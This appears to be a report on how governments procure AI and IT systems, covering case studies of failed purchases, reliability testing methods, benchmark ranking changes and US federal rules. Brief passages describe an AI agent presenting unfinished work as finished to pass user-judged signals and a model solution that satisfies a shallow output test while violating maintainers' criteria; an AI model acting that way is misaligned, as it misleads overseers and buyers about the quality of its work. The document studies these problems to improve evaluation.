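Higher standards did not make voters better at telling models apart. When they chose a winner in 2024, they picked the higher-rated model about two-thirds of the time, and that share didn't change over the eight months. If voters had been learning to discount polish, models that relied on it should have started losing to others. The ratings come from votes, so the study can't show whether voters moved closer to the correct answer, and an average can also hide changes that cancel out. But the steady share gives no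 sign that voters changed what they valued.

Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether voters expected more or read more closely. Closer reading would help the benefits agency because caseworkers would catch more mistakes. But a caseworker who only expects more may become dissatisfied with a reliable assistant because newer ones write better letters, and the agency might then replace it with a more polished but less reliable one.

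### Cancelling, switching and renewing

Many buyers change their minds, but market data rarely show why. In a 2025 survey by the research firm S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of companies said they had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. On average, respondents dropped 46% of projects between the trial stage and wide use. Demonstrations may have misled them into starting bad projects, or the trials may have worked as intended, exposing bad projects before they became expensive. Companies also cancelled projects over cost, privacy and security, which have little to do with whether the system worked.

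Moving to a different vendor is less common. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed companies that build products on AI models. In the previous year, 11% had switched vendors, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same vendor, and 23% had made no change. A vendor with a disappointing product may therefore keep its customers if it releases a better version soon enough. That rewards improvement, but it also means early exaggeration does the vendor little harm.

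Devin's sales fit this explanation. Amplifying (2026), a site that tracks the use of AI tools, puts Cognition's annualised revenue at $492 million, including revenue from Windsurf, a code editor Cognition bought in 2025. Cognition says that business use of Devin grew by 50% a month for six months, or about elevenfold. The critical reviews clearly did not ruin the company. Revenue alone can't show whether customers came back because Devin had improved, because they had learned to use it better, or because, like the programmers METR studied, they overestimated how much it helped them.

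Four months after those first ten tasks went so badly, the Liquid AI engineer had learned what Devin could realistically do and was checking everything it produced. The engineer's *Thoughts on Devin after Four Months* (tuliren, 2025) called $500 a month a good investment, and the engineer had also bought a personal subscription. Devin still failed when a task became slightly more complex. The engineer now treated it like a group of interns, three to five for each human engineer, and the human engineer had to finish the interns' work.

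Programmers are well placed to learn this way, because faulty code often fails visibly when someone runs it. They can also subscribe by the month. The benefits agency's caseworkers would get much less feedback, since many applicants never challenge a wrong decision. After four months, the caseworkers might still not know which letters were wrong, even if they had noticed which ones read badly.

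## What public-sector IT failures show about demonstrations

Governments leave a better record of failed IT purchases than companies, which can drop a system they regret buying without telling anyone. Auditors can read officials' emails and test results and publish what the officials knew when they committed to a system. For each of six well-known cases, three of them from before the current wave of AI, this section covers what decision-makers saw beforehand, what testing they cut or ignored, what the inquiry blamed, and whether a demonstration changed the decision.

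### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov is the US government's website for buying private health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. In 2011 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), invited 16 pre-approved companies to bid on the core of the system. Four bid, and CMS judged only CGI Federal's proposal technically acceptable. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017) interviewed 86 people about what went wrong between the bidding and the launch on October 1, 2013.

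CMS learned most from a demonstration that went badly. In July 2013 CGI Federal was late with Account Lite, a fairly simple component that let people create accounts before enrolment opened. When the company demonstrated the component, it worked poorly, and CMS staff found 105 defects. The failure alarmed several offices and prompted a rethink that led CMS to launch with fewer features and no Spanish-language site.

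About a month before HealthCare.gov launched, CMS asked CGI Federal to demonstrate the insurance application live for the agency's leaders, and the company brought screenshots instead. One official complained, "You can't test drive a Ferrari just by looking at pictures," but the leaders did not conclude that the project was in trouble. CGI Federal then gave two successful live demonstrations in the last few weeks before the launch.

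Those two successes were poor evidence about launch day, when 250,000 people used the site at once, five times as many as CMS had expected. After the launch, CMS found that some operations sent the database more than 100 requests when one or two should have been enough. Nobody watching a single user would notice the difference, but if 250,000 users each triggered such an operation, the database would have to answer more than 25 million requests instead of at most 500,000. The site began to fail within two hours, and only six people managed to choose a plan on the first day.

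CMS never completed an end-to-end test of all the parts working together, because the parts arrived too late. On September 26 it ran a limited test of how many users the site could handle. The result was so poor that officials drove straight to the hosting company and asked it to double the site's capacity in 72 hours. This limited test led to faster action than either of the successful demonstrations.

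The inspector general put most weight on the lack of a clear leader. CMS also kept changing its requirements into 2013, supervised its main contractor poorly and took little action on 18 documented warnings. It never seriously discussed a delay, partly because some staff wrongly believed that the law fixed the October date. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) also attributes the problems to ineffective planning and oversight.

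The expected value of the six main contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million, and CGI Federal's alone from $58 million to $207 million. CMS had agreed to cover the company's costs, so it also had to pay for the hours spent correcting defects. GAO found that CMS withheld about $267,000 in fees, roughly 2% of the $12.5 million in fees it paid. Under those terms, a vendor loses little if its system works in a demonstration but fails in use.

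CMS and its contractors had the site working for large numbers of people within two months, and 5.4 million people had chosen a plan by the end of the first enrolment period.

### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Phoenix was supposed to replace the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 Canadian federal employees. IBM won the contract in June 2011 after a public competition. A year later it estimated that the work would cost C$274 million, but the government had approved only C$155 million. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the three executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, instead of asking for more money.

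The executives had planned to try Phoenix in one department first to find out whether it was ready. In June 2015 they cancelled this pilot because the software had major defects and they could not reschedule without delaying the launch.

The auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions that Phoenix needed at launch. Thirty were missing, and a fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests and never been retested. In total, about 46 of the 111, or just over 40%, were missing or had failed. If an official had picked ten of the 111 at random and asked to see them work, the chance that all ten were present and had passed would have been about 0.3%. A vendor that chose its own ten from the remaining 65 could still have given a perfect demonstration. Ten examples are too few to separate a good system from a fairly good one, but they are enough to expose one as bad as Phoenix if the seller doesn't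 choose them.

The deputy minister, the department's most senior official, needed such a test because he relied entirely on the executives. The executives, who did not need one because they already had a summary of the unresolved defects, told him on February 18, 2016 that everything was ready. The first 34 departments and agencies switched to Phoenix six days later.

Two outside reviews could have given a more accurate view of the project. The department hired S.i. Systems to judge whether Phoenix was ready, but the executives helped write the interview questions and approved the list of interviewees, who were all project staff. S.i. Systems concluded that Phoenix could go ahead, despite its findings about security and the lack of tested contingency plans. The consultancy Gartner, which a different part of government had hired, recommended starting with a few departments that had simple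 pay needs and running the old system alongside the new one. The executives did not consider Gartner's report before the launch.

The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) reports that about 51% of employees had an error in their pay by April 2017, and that unresolved errors totalled more than C$520 million by June. The department took four months to recognise that it had a serious problem, even though employees could check their own payslips.

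Ten years later, Canada is still paying for the decision. A senior official estimated that dealing with the errors had cost C$5.1 billion, compared with C$309 million to create the system, according to iNFOnews' *Fixing problems with Phoenix payroll system cost taxpayers $5.1 billion* (2025). The Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system* reported a backlog of more than 233,000 transactions in September 2025 and a preliminary cost of more than C$4.2 billion for a replacement, Dayforce. By March 2026, the backlog had fallen 65% from its peak, according to the Government of Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026).

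The government plans to introduce Dayforce in two departments first and test it in parallel with Phoenix, much as Gartner had recommended the first time. However, in January 2026 it shortened the schedule by about three years.

### The National Programme for IT in the NHS

England's National Programme for IT, launched in 2002, was meant to give every National Health Service (NHS) patient an electronic care record by 2010. The government signed five ten-year contracts for the record systems, worth about £5 billion in total, with four suppliers: Accenture, BT, Computer Sciences Corporation and Fujitsu.

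The NHS IT programme awarded its contracts quickly. In May 2003 potential bidders received a 500-page draft specification and had five weeks to respond, according to an MP's speech in Parallel Parliament's *Information Technology (NHS)* (2011). The National Audit Office (2006) praised the speed and approved of officials keeping at least two bidders in each competition until the end. Digital Health's *NAO gives positive account of NHS CfH* reports that most of the contracts took less than ten months to complete, compared with an average of 27 months for a single privately financed public project.

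Officials were comparing plans for software that did not fully exist. In 2007 a parliamentary committee reported that hospitals had barely begun to introduce the clinical software because suppliers had not finished developing the essential parts. The National Audit Office (2008) reported that hospitals in the North, Midlands and East were still installing a stopgap, iPM, while they waited for the intended product, Lorenzo. Even an honest live demonstration in 2003 could not have shown staff the software they would eventually get.

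The original contracts covered 171 acute trusts, the organisations that run general hospitals. The National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011) found that the government had since cut the number to 122, and that suppliers had delivered systems to only 19. By then the programme had spent £6.4 billion of a planned £11.4 billion. That spending also gave the NHS a broadband network and a system for sharing X-rays. The government announced in September 2011 that it would break up the programme.

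Some of the contract terms protected the public. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twentieth Report* states that by March 2006 the programme had paid suppliers £654 million instead of the expected £1,448 million, because they were behind schedule. Accenture set aside $450 million for losses and handed its contracts to Computer Sciences Corporation. The suppliers carried a good part of the risk of delay, whereas CMS had carried most of it on HealthCare.gov. But they still did not produce systems that suited most hospitals. In London, the government halved the number of acute hospital systems and dropped more than 1,200 doctors' practices, but saved only £73 million out of £1,021 million, largely because tailoring the systems to the remaining hospitals was expensive.

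The MP who chaired the parliamentary committee thought the main mistake was to impose one system on very different organisations, which she called "unworkable" in UK Parliament's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011). Haste also played a part. Digital Health's *NPfIT scrutinised by Public Accounts Committee* quotes a former NHS official who worked on the programme early on and said the urgency to buy had "trumped all other considerations".

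### Three purchases of AI

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat two champions of the US television quiz *Jeopardy!* in a famous demonstration of AI. The following year, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston hired IBM to adapt Watson to recommend cancer treatments, starting with leukaemia. By the time the University of Texas System audited the project in 2016, the centre had spent about $62 million on outside firms, including $39 million on IBM, and doctors were still not using the tool to treat patients. The centre had meanwhile changed its electronic records system, and nobody had adapted Watson to the new one.

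The auditors blamed the way the centre had bought the system. Project leaders had bypassed its usual purchasing procedures and its IT department. The auditors expressly gave no opinion on whether Watson worked, so their report is not evidence that its recommendations were bad. The report also cannot show how far the quiz show influenced the purchase. But answering general knowledge questions with short, known answers is very different from treating leukaemia, and the IT department might at least have raised the problem of connecting Watson to patient records if it had reviewed the purchase.

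The second case is Ed, a chatbot for the Los Angeles school district. In 2023 the district agreed to pay AllHere, a start-up, up to $6 million over five years to build it. The district unveiled Ed in March 2024 as a personal assistant for students and their families. Within about three months, AllHere had furloughed most of its staff and the district had switched the chatbot off, after spending about $3 million. A former AllHere manager also said the chatbot had handled students' data in ways that broke the district's rules.

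In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors. They alleged that the company had claimed $3.7 million in revenue for 2020, when it had earned about $11,000. A buyer would have had to inspect the company's accounts to learn that it was running out of money, because even a long trial of the chatbot would not have revealed this. AllHere may also be an example of the last-sale problem described by Klein and Leffler, since a company close to collapse has little reason to protect its reputation.

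In the summer of 2024, New York City police tested AI weapons scanners from a company called Evolv at 20 subway stations over 30 days. They had not signed a contract with Evolv when they released the results. In 2,749 scans, the machines found 12 knives and no guns, and raised 118 false alarms, a rate of 4.3%. Roughly nine out of ten alarms were false.

The pilot gave a useful estimate of false alarms but almost no information about missed weapons, because nobody knows how many guns passengers were carrying. To measure misses, testers have to carry weapons through the scanner. Even if the scanner caught 20 out of 20, its miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. The benefits agency would have the same problem with rare but serious errors. A month of ordinary cases might include only a handful of the kind it most needs to check, so it would have to add some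 deliberately.

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. It cited a school where a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but included no fine.

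| Case | What officials saw before committing | Testing cut, ignored or missing | What the inquiry blamed | Did a demonstration change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov | Written proposals, then live demonstrations before launch | No end-to-end test | Unclear leadership, late changes, weak supervision | A bad one led to fewer features. None delayed the launch |
| Phoenix | Assurances from the project's executives | Pilot cancelled, failed tests not repeated | Project management, no independent oversight | No sign of it |
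| NHS programme | Bids to meet a written specification | Contracts signed before the software was finished | Unrealistic timetable, one system for all | No sign of it |
| Watson | Unclear, though the quiz win was famous | Usual IT review bypassed | Purchasing procedures | Unknown |
| Ed | Unclear | Company's finances were the hidden risk | Prosecutors allege fraud against investors | Unknown. The public launch came after the contract |
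| Evolv in New York | A 30-day pilot | No measure of missed weapons | Regulator blamed the company's marketing claims | The pilot came before any contract |

### Did demonstrations cause the failures?

No inquiry established in any of the six cases that a demonstration won the contract, so the record offers little support for the idea that officials bought bad systems because they saw good demonstrations. Demonstrations gave false comfort most clearly at HealthCare.gov, where two succeeded, but these came two years after CMS had chosen its contractor. By then CMS also had better evidence, which it did not act on.

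Changing requirements explain much of what went wrong. CMS was still deciding how HealthCare.gov should work while CGI Federal was building it. In the NHS programme, Fujitsu and the government disagreed over payment for changes to the system. Fujitsu called them new requirements, while the government said most were repairs needed to make the product usable. The government ended the contract in 2008. A demonstration can help here, because people who see an early version often realise they asked for the wrong thing.

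Deadlines mattered in all three of the older projects. Phoenix executives cut the gap between the two stages of the launch from seven months to two, which left little time to learn from the first stage. Officials under that kind of pressure would have been short of time to test the system whether they had chosen it from a demonstration, a written bid or a published ranking.

HealthCare.gov also offers an unusually good comparison for judging the effect of skill, because CMS told two contractors to use the same unfamiliar database software. QSSI, which built the part that exchanged data with other agencies, hired enough specialists and did not report the same difficulties as CGI Federal. According to both CMS and the software's maker, CGI Federal never had as many specialists as it needed. It struggled with the database until the end. The choice of product clearly doesn't explain the gap,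 since both contractors used the same software, but staffing may not explain all of it either, because the two jobs were different.

Phoenix had a staffing problem that no software test would have revealed. The plan depended on each pay adviser at a new national centre handling 400 employees' files once Phoenix was running. Before the launch, advisers there were handling about 150 each, fewer than the average of 184 under the old arrangements. Even if the software had worked perfectly, they would have had to handle more than two and a half times as many files to meet the plan. Many were new to the job, because experienced advisers had not moved to the centre.

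In the most damaging pattern, bad news did not reach the people who could have acted on it. CMS's technical staff believed they would succeed in the end, so they avoided alarming their leaders. In Canada, 14 departments and agencies reported significant concerns about Phoenix just before senior officials from across the government met to hear about the launch. The project's representatives assured those officials that they had dealt with the problems or had procedures for doing so.

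Even auditors may soften bad news. Strong criticisms in an early draft of the National Audit Office's 2006 report on the NHS programme disappeared after revisions from the Department of Health, according to Digital Health's *Criticisms of NHS IT programme were cut from NAO report* (2006). The head of the audit office had already denied giving in to pressure, saying "I was not ground down" in Public Finance's *NAO was not pressured to produce positive NHS IT report, says Bourn* (2006).

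Polished internal reports misled officials in Canada. Each department filled in a checklist about its readiness for Phoenix, and the project team turned the answers into dashboards. These showed the departments as ready, even though departments had warned in the checklists that hundreds of employees might receive the wrong pay or none at all. The team could not explain to auditors how it had calculated some of the ratings. Like a sales demonstration, a dashboard of this kind is quick to take in, and the people who prepare it choose what it includes.

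Inquiries tend to favor explanations that blame management, because a government auditor's job is to examine management and an audit will usually find faults there. None of these inquiries compared contractors chosen by demonstration with contractors chosen another way. The lack of findings about demonstrations is therefore only weak evidence that demonstrations did no harm. But the inquiries do document several other causes in detail, and those causes would have been enough to make most of these projects fail.

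### Why a list of failures can't show how often demonstrations work

Suppose a researcher studies 120 failed purchases and finds that officials had watched a demonstration before 80 of them. That finding is compatible with demonstrations making failure either more likely or less likely.

| | If demonstrations help | If demonstrations harm |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases after a demonstration | 800 | 500 |
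| Of these, failed | 80 (10%) | 80 (16%) |
| Purchases on written bids alone | 200 | 500 |
| Of these, failed | 40 (20%) | 40 (8%) |

The two columns contain the same failures and differ only in their successes, which rarely get long reports. The six cases here are an even worse sample than the researcher's 120, because they are famous and most were large, expensive or politically embarrassing. They would not include a small agency that bought a decent chatbot after an hour's demonstration.

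Warning signs have the same problem. The eighteen documented warnings about HealthCare.gov look decisive now that we know its launch went badly, but large projects that end well may get just as many. One CMS official recalled feeling before the launch that "it is always like this on major projects". CMS had postponed the website for Medicare's prescription drug benefit several times before launching it three weeks late, and it had fixed problems in other large programmes after they opened. Officials who had been through those launches had some reason to think they could fix HealthCare.gov's problems too.

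A fair test would cover every purchase of a certain type over several years, record how officials chose each system, and measure how well it worked two years later. Even then, agencies might ask for demonstrations mainly when a purchase is risky, which would make demonstrations look worse than they are. Assigning the method at random would remove this bias, but few agencies would agree to it for a large contract. The figures from 18F and the Department of Homeland Security come from better samples than this one because they cover whole groups of purchases, including successes, but they don't show what happened after the contracts were awarded.

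Individual failures are still useful for showing how things go wrong. HealthCare.gov passed two live demonstrations and failed within hours of opening, but a single case cannot show how common such failures are.

### Who supplies the evaluator's information

In the Phoenix case, the executives whose project was under review chose whom the reviewers would interview. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, describes a similar arrangement in how the US federal government checks technology companies.

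In 2011 the US government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to check the security of cloud services that store and process agencies' data. It relies on outside assessors, who are hired and paid by the companies they assess. Microsoft spent five years seeking approval for a cloud service called GCC High. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that two assessors had recommended the service although they could not examine it fully. One of the firms denied this and the other did not respond. FedRAMP eventually approved the service despite serious reservations, in part because it lacked the resources to continue the review.

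FedRAMP also set up what ProPublica calls a "back channel", through which assessors could raise concerns they might leave out of official reports for fear of losing clients. This suggests that at least some officials did not fully trust the written reports. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the programme, says paying assessors this way creates no inherent conflict of interest for professionals who meet ethical and contractual standards. It did not answer questions about the back channel.

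A lenient assessor makes a pass much less informative, and an agency can't tell from the certificate how lenient the assessor was. Suppose one product in five has a serious flaw. If an assessor reports 80% of serious flaws and raises no false alarms, a product that passes has about a 5% chance of being flawed. If the assessor reports only 20% of them, the chance is about 17%, only slightly below the 20% chance with no assessment.

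FedRAMP assessors check security rather than the accuracy of an AI system's answers, but a vendor-paid accuracy test would create the same incentive. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories had been hiring the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random selection of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

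Sellers can also shape what agencies learn about a product by charging almost nothing for it at first. The Trump administration's 2025 discount agreements let federal agencies use ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. A nearly free year is in some ways better than a demonstration, because staff can try the product on their own work and record its mistakes. But it also gives them time to build their routines around the product, and the later price may be much higher. The General Services Administration (GSA) warns that usage costs can grow quickly and advises agencies to set limits.

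ProPublica reports that this happened with Microsoft's free security upgrade, which left agencies that had installed it with little choice but to pay when the free period ended. A former Microsoft salesperson said the plan was "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft says its only aim was to answer an urgent government request.

A low price also removes a reason to compare products. An official who needs approval to spend $100,000 has to explain why one product is better than another, but hardly anyone will ask them to justify spending $1. If the benefits agency accepts such an offer, it should decide before the trial starts how it will count errors and who will count them, and it should try at least one rival product on the same cases. Otherwise, it will know only the product it was given when it has to decide whether to pay the full price.

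## Can tests on the buyer's own work predict reliability at a reasonable cost?

The benefits agency has four main ways to count errors before it commits to a system, and it can combine them.

| Test | What it reveals | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cases from the agency's own files | How often each assistant is right on the agency's kind of work | Officials' time to agree on the right answers | New kinds of case, and the effect on staff |
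| Repeated runs of the same case | Whether an assistant answers the same way each time | Computer time and marking | Problems in cases outside the sample |
| Parallel pilot with random assignment | What happens when staff and applicants use each assistant | Two installations, and errors that affect real people | Wrong answers that nobody checks |
| Payment tied to results | Whether a vendor will bet on its own reliability | Regular audits and a higher price | Anything the contract doesn't measure |

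### Hidden cases from the agency's files

Suppose officials draw closed cases at random from last year's files, agree on the right answer to each, and put the questions to both assistants without showing the vendors the questions first. As in the opening example, one assistant fails on 2% of cases and its rival on 10%. The table assumes that officials toss a coin if the assistants tie. It also assumes that staff time costs $50 an hour and that each case takes 80 minutes, with an hour to agree on the answer and ten minutes to mark each of the two replies.

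| Cases | Better assistant ahead | Tie | Worse assistant ahead | Expected wrong answers per 100,000 | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 35% | 7% | 4,000 | $700 |
| 50 | 94% | 4% | 2% | 2,300 | $3,300 |
| 100 | 99% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 2,050 | $6,700 |

Testing on 100 cases instead of 10 costs about $6,000 more and prevents roughly 1,900 wrong answers in every 100,000, or about $3 per error prevented. A wrongly refused claim would usually cost an applicant far more.

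Testing is worse value for money when the vendors' failure rates are close. If they fail on 2% and 3% of cases, a 300-case test costing $20,000 would put the worse one ahead 18% of the time. But choosing the worse one would add 1,000 errors per 100,000 cases instead of 8,000, so the agency could reasonably stop testing at that point and decide on price.

It takes more cases to establish that the winner is good enough. If a system gets through n independent cases without failing, the highest failure rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

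$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The earlier figures of about 26% after ten clean cases and 14% after 20 come from this formula. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean cases, but an assistant that fails once in 1,000 cases would still make at least one mistake in 300 about a quarter of the time. The agency would do better to set a limit that allows some failures. For instance, six failures in 300 would rule out a true rate above about 4%.

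As with the subway scanners, officials should add extra cases of the kinds that worry them and count those separately. If one case in 20 involves a self-employed applicant, 300 random cases will include only about 15, and a system that gets all 15 right could still fail on up to 18% of such cases.

The official answers may also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used a simulated airline help desk from the τ-bench benchmark, in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks. When they kept only the other 26, accuracy rose significantly for all the agents. Some agents had also looked overconfident because the answer key marked their correct answers wrong. Past decisions in the agency's files will contain mistakes too, which is why the example allows an hour per case.

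The agency's own files at least contain the right mix of work, whereas the arena votes that Jung and colleagues studied included 205 versions of a question about how many r's are in "strawberry".

### Running the same case again

Two assistants can both be right 90% of the time and need quite different handling. One may always fail on the same tenth of cases, while the other may fail on any case one time in ten. A single run of each case can't tell them apart. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and calculate

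$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

where T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task t. The first assistant scores 1, because every p_t is either 0 or 1. The second scores 0.64 over many runs, because every p_t is 0.9.

If the first assistant's failures all involve self-employed applicants, the agency can send those applicants to a caseworker. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer wouldn't help with the first assistant, but it may reduce the second assistant's failures, which the agency can't predict. For yes-or-no decisions with independent errors, it would cut the second assistant's failure rate from 10% to 2.8%.

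Small failure rates add up quickly over a run of tasks. An assistant that succeeds on 95% of tasks completes 20 in a row only 36% of the time. To have a 95% chance of completing all 20, it would need to succeed on 99.7% of tasks.

The agency is more likely to catch consistent failures by testing many different cases than by repeating a few, even though extra runs cost little once officials have agreed on the answers. If an assistant always fails on the same 2% of cases, ten runs of each of 30 cases have a 55% chance of producing 300 correct results. With 300 different cases, the chance of a perfect score falls to 0.2%.

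The agency should also vary the wording of its test requests. Many models in the Rabanser study had trouble with reworded requests, though most performed well when the researchers made the surrounding software fail or changed its data formats. Buying the largest model would not necessarily help, since smaller ones were often at least as consistent from run to run.

A count of failures also leaves out their severity. On the airline tasks, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues keep such violations out of their overall reliability score, because an average would make an agent look good if it behaved safely 99% of the time and did catastrophic harm in the other 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends examining everything an agent does during a task, as well as the result. For example, an assistant could reach the right decision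 after opening the wrong applicant's records.

These findings come from only two benchmarks, each with one software set-up, and an AI judge assessed the violations. The researchers work at Princeton, though OpenAI and Google gave them computing credits.

### Trying both assistants on live work

Closed files can't show whether caseworkers will catch an assistant's mistakes or whether applicants will understand its letters. To find out, the agency needs to run a pilot, assigning each new application at random to one assistant or the other. If caseworkers chose, they might give the hard cases to the assistant they trusted more, which would make it look worse.

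The largest running example of random assignment is Agent Arena, where Arena picks the model for each session. In one week it handled 160,480 tasks. At launch it scored sessions on five signals:

- whether the user marked the task a success
- whether the user's praise outnumbered complaints
- whether the agent fixed what the user corrected
- how quickly it recovered from command errors
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist.

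For each signal, Arena estimates a model's effect as

$$\text{effect of model } m = \text{average result with } m - \text{average result with a model picked at random}$$

The second average can be skewed if some models appear more often than others. Suppose model A succeeds in 80% of 600 sessions, B in 70% of 300 and C in 60% of 100. The plain average over all 1,000 sessions is 75%, but a user equally likely to get any of the three models would have a 70% chance of success. Arena weights sessions to correct for this, which in this example makes A's effect +10 points and C's −10. It also gives recent sessions more weight and publishes a margin of error.

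Since users don't choose the model, a model's lead can't come from getting easier tasks, except by chance. Live use also reveals costs that a price list doesn't. Arena found that some models with low list prices were expensive in practice because they took more steps or needed more turns to satisfy the user.

But Arena's users are not benefits caseworkers, and three of its original signals depend on what users notice. An agent that presents unfinished work as finished could do well on all three. A pilot that relied on staff opinion would have the same weakness, as the British evaluations of Copilot showed. The agency would therefore need a second caseworker to recheck a random sample of files from each assistant.

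A pilot also exposes real people to errors. If each assistant handled 1,000 applications, one would get about 20 wrong and the other about 100. The agency could avoid most of the harm by having the assistants draft decisions while caseworkers decided every case as usual, but it would then learn less about how staff behave once they rely on the drafts. Hidden cases are a better first step because they can eliminate the weaker assistant before it handles any real applications.

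### Paying for results

In an earlier example, a vendor saved $60,000 a year by supplying an unreliable assistant. Suppose that assistant fails on 10% of cases and a reliable one on 2%. If the agency checks 100 randomly chosen files a month, it should find about 120 errors a year from the unreliable assistant and 24 from the reliable one. If the contract deducts $625 for each error found, the vendor loses about $60,000 a year more by supplying the unreliable assistant, which cancels the saving.

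The reliable vendor would still expect to lose $15,000 a year and would presumably add that to its price. At ten minutes a file, the checks would cost the agency another $10,000. The total of $25,000 is less than the $36,600 a year the agency would have to pay above cost to keep a vendor honest through reputation alone under a five-year contract.

Such terms also help the agency choose. A vendor that knows its assistant fails on a tenth of cases would expect to lose $75,000 a year in deductions, so it has good reason to bid higher or not bid at all. This doesn't work with a company that expects to go out of business before the deductions take effect, or with one that doesn't know its own error rate.

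The agency has to be careful about what it pays for. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a vendor neglects whatever the contract leaves out, and a fee for each closed file would reward bluffing. OMB encourages federal agencies to use performance-based contracts for AI but tells them to consider carefully whether their measures are tied to the outcomes they want.

### Whether fuller tests change the ranking

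Several recent results suggest that longer, more realistic tests rank AI systems differently from short ones, so a buyer who runs only short tests to save money may choose a different system.

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 AI agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Users set a task on a Windows or Ubuntu desktop, watched recordings of two unnamed agents attempting it on identical machines, and judged which did better and whether each had succeeded. The ranking is based on 2,201 votes.

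Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second, ahead of OpenAI's Operator and ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5, which had both beaten it on two standard web-browsing benchmarks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. The researchers also split 1,000 of the users' tasks by whether they resembled tasks in another benchmark, OSWorld. UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on the similar tasks than on the rest, so a buyer with different work would have overrated it by relying on OSWorld.

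Users in this study mostly preferred the agent that got the task right. They also gave agents credit for asking sensible questions and recovering from mistakes, even when two agents had completed about the same amount of the task. This result is more encouraging than the evidence on chat answers, perhaps because users who set a practical task and watch the work can see whether it succeeded. Even so, the top-ranked agent, Claude Sonnet 4, was right only 52% of the time. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, so their success rates are out of date, but the lesson about ranking doesn't depend on those rates. Two authors worked at Amazon's cloud business, which sells AI services.

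In June 2026, Cognition, the company behind Devin, introduced FrontierCode, a benchmark meant to test whether the people who maintain a software project would accept an AI's changes. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and marking criteria for their own projects. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

In one task, the AI had to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The user would see the right text, but the lines could end up in different places if someone later changed where warnings go. This solution fails the maintainer's criteria, but it would pass a test that checked only the printed text.

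In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced the tasks with larger ones from more projects. On average, the model solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
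| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

All six models scored within eight points of one another on the old version, so a buyer might have chosen the cheapest. On the new version, the top two lead the rest by at least 14 points.

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third to last of these six. A month earlier, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had advertised the model's 50.0% score as within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's, at a much lower price. The announcement shows a similar pattern on another pair of tests. SWE-2 beat GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (92.8% to 89.9%) but lost to it on the newer Terminal-Bench 4 (27.3% to 57.9%). Cognition may have fitted SWE-2 too closely to the older tests, or the model may be weaker on harder work. The second explanation is plausible because three rival models also dropped 19 to 23 points on the new FrontierCode.

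Cognition has a conflict of interest in running a benchmark that ranks its own products. But it published a result that made its model look worse, which is some reason to trust the test.

FrontierCode also shows how expensive a good test can be. Each task took its maintainer more than 40 hours, so the original 150 tasks took more than 6,000 hours, or more than $600,000 at $100 an hour. Maintainers spent much of that time writing criteria that would accept many different valid solutions. An eligibility decision usually has one right answer, so the agency's cases should be far cheaper to prepare, but the criteria for marking the letters that explain those decisions could also have to accept many valid versions.

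### What US rules require

OMB's memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test proposed solutions "to the greatest extent practicable" when they evaluate bids for AI. Contracts must also let the agency monitor the system regularly, for example every quarter. When an agency runs an independent evaluation, it must use data it has defined itself. The vendor should not have access to this data, which should be as close as possible to what the system will process in use.

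That nearly describes the hidden-case test. But the requirement to use the agency's data is among the terms for monitoring after purchase, and OMB does not specify what agencies should test on before they choose. Agencies may also let the vendor do the later testing, if they watch it closely and get results detailed enough for someone to verify or reproduce where practicable. The memorandum sets no minimum number of cases and no pass mark, so an agency that asked ten questions could plausibly claim to have complied if it considered asking more impracticable.

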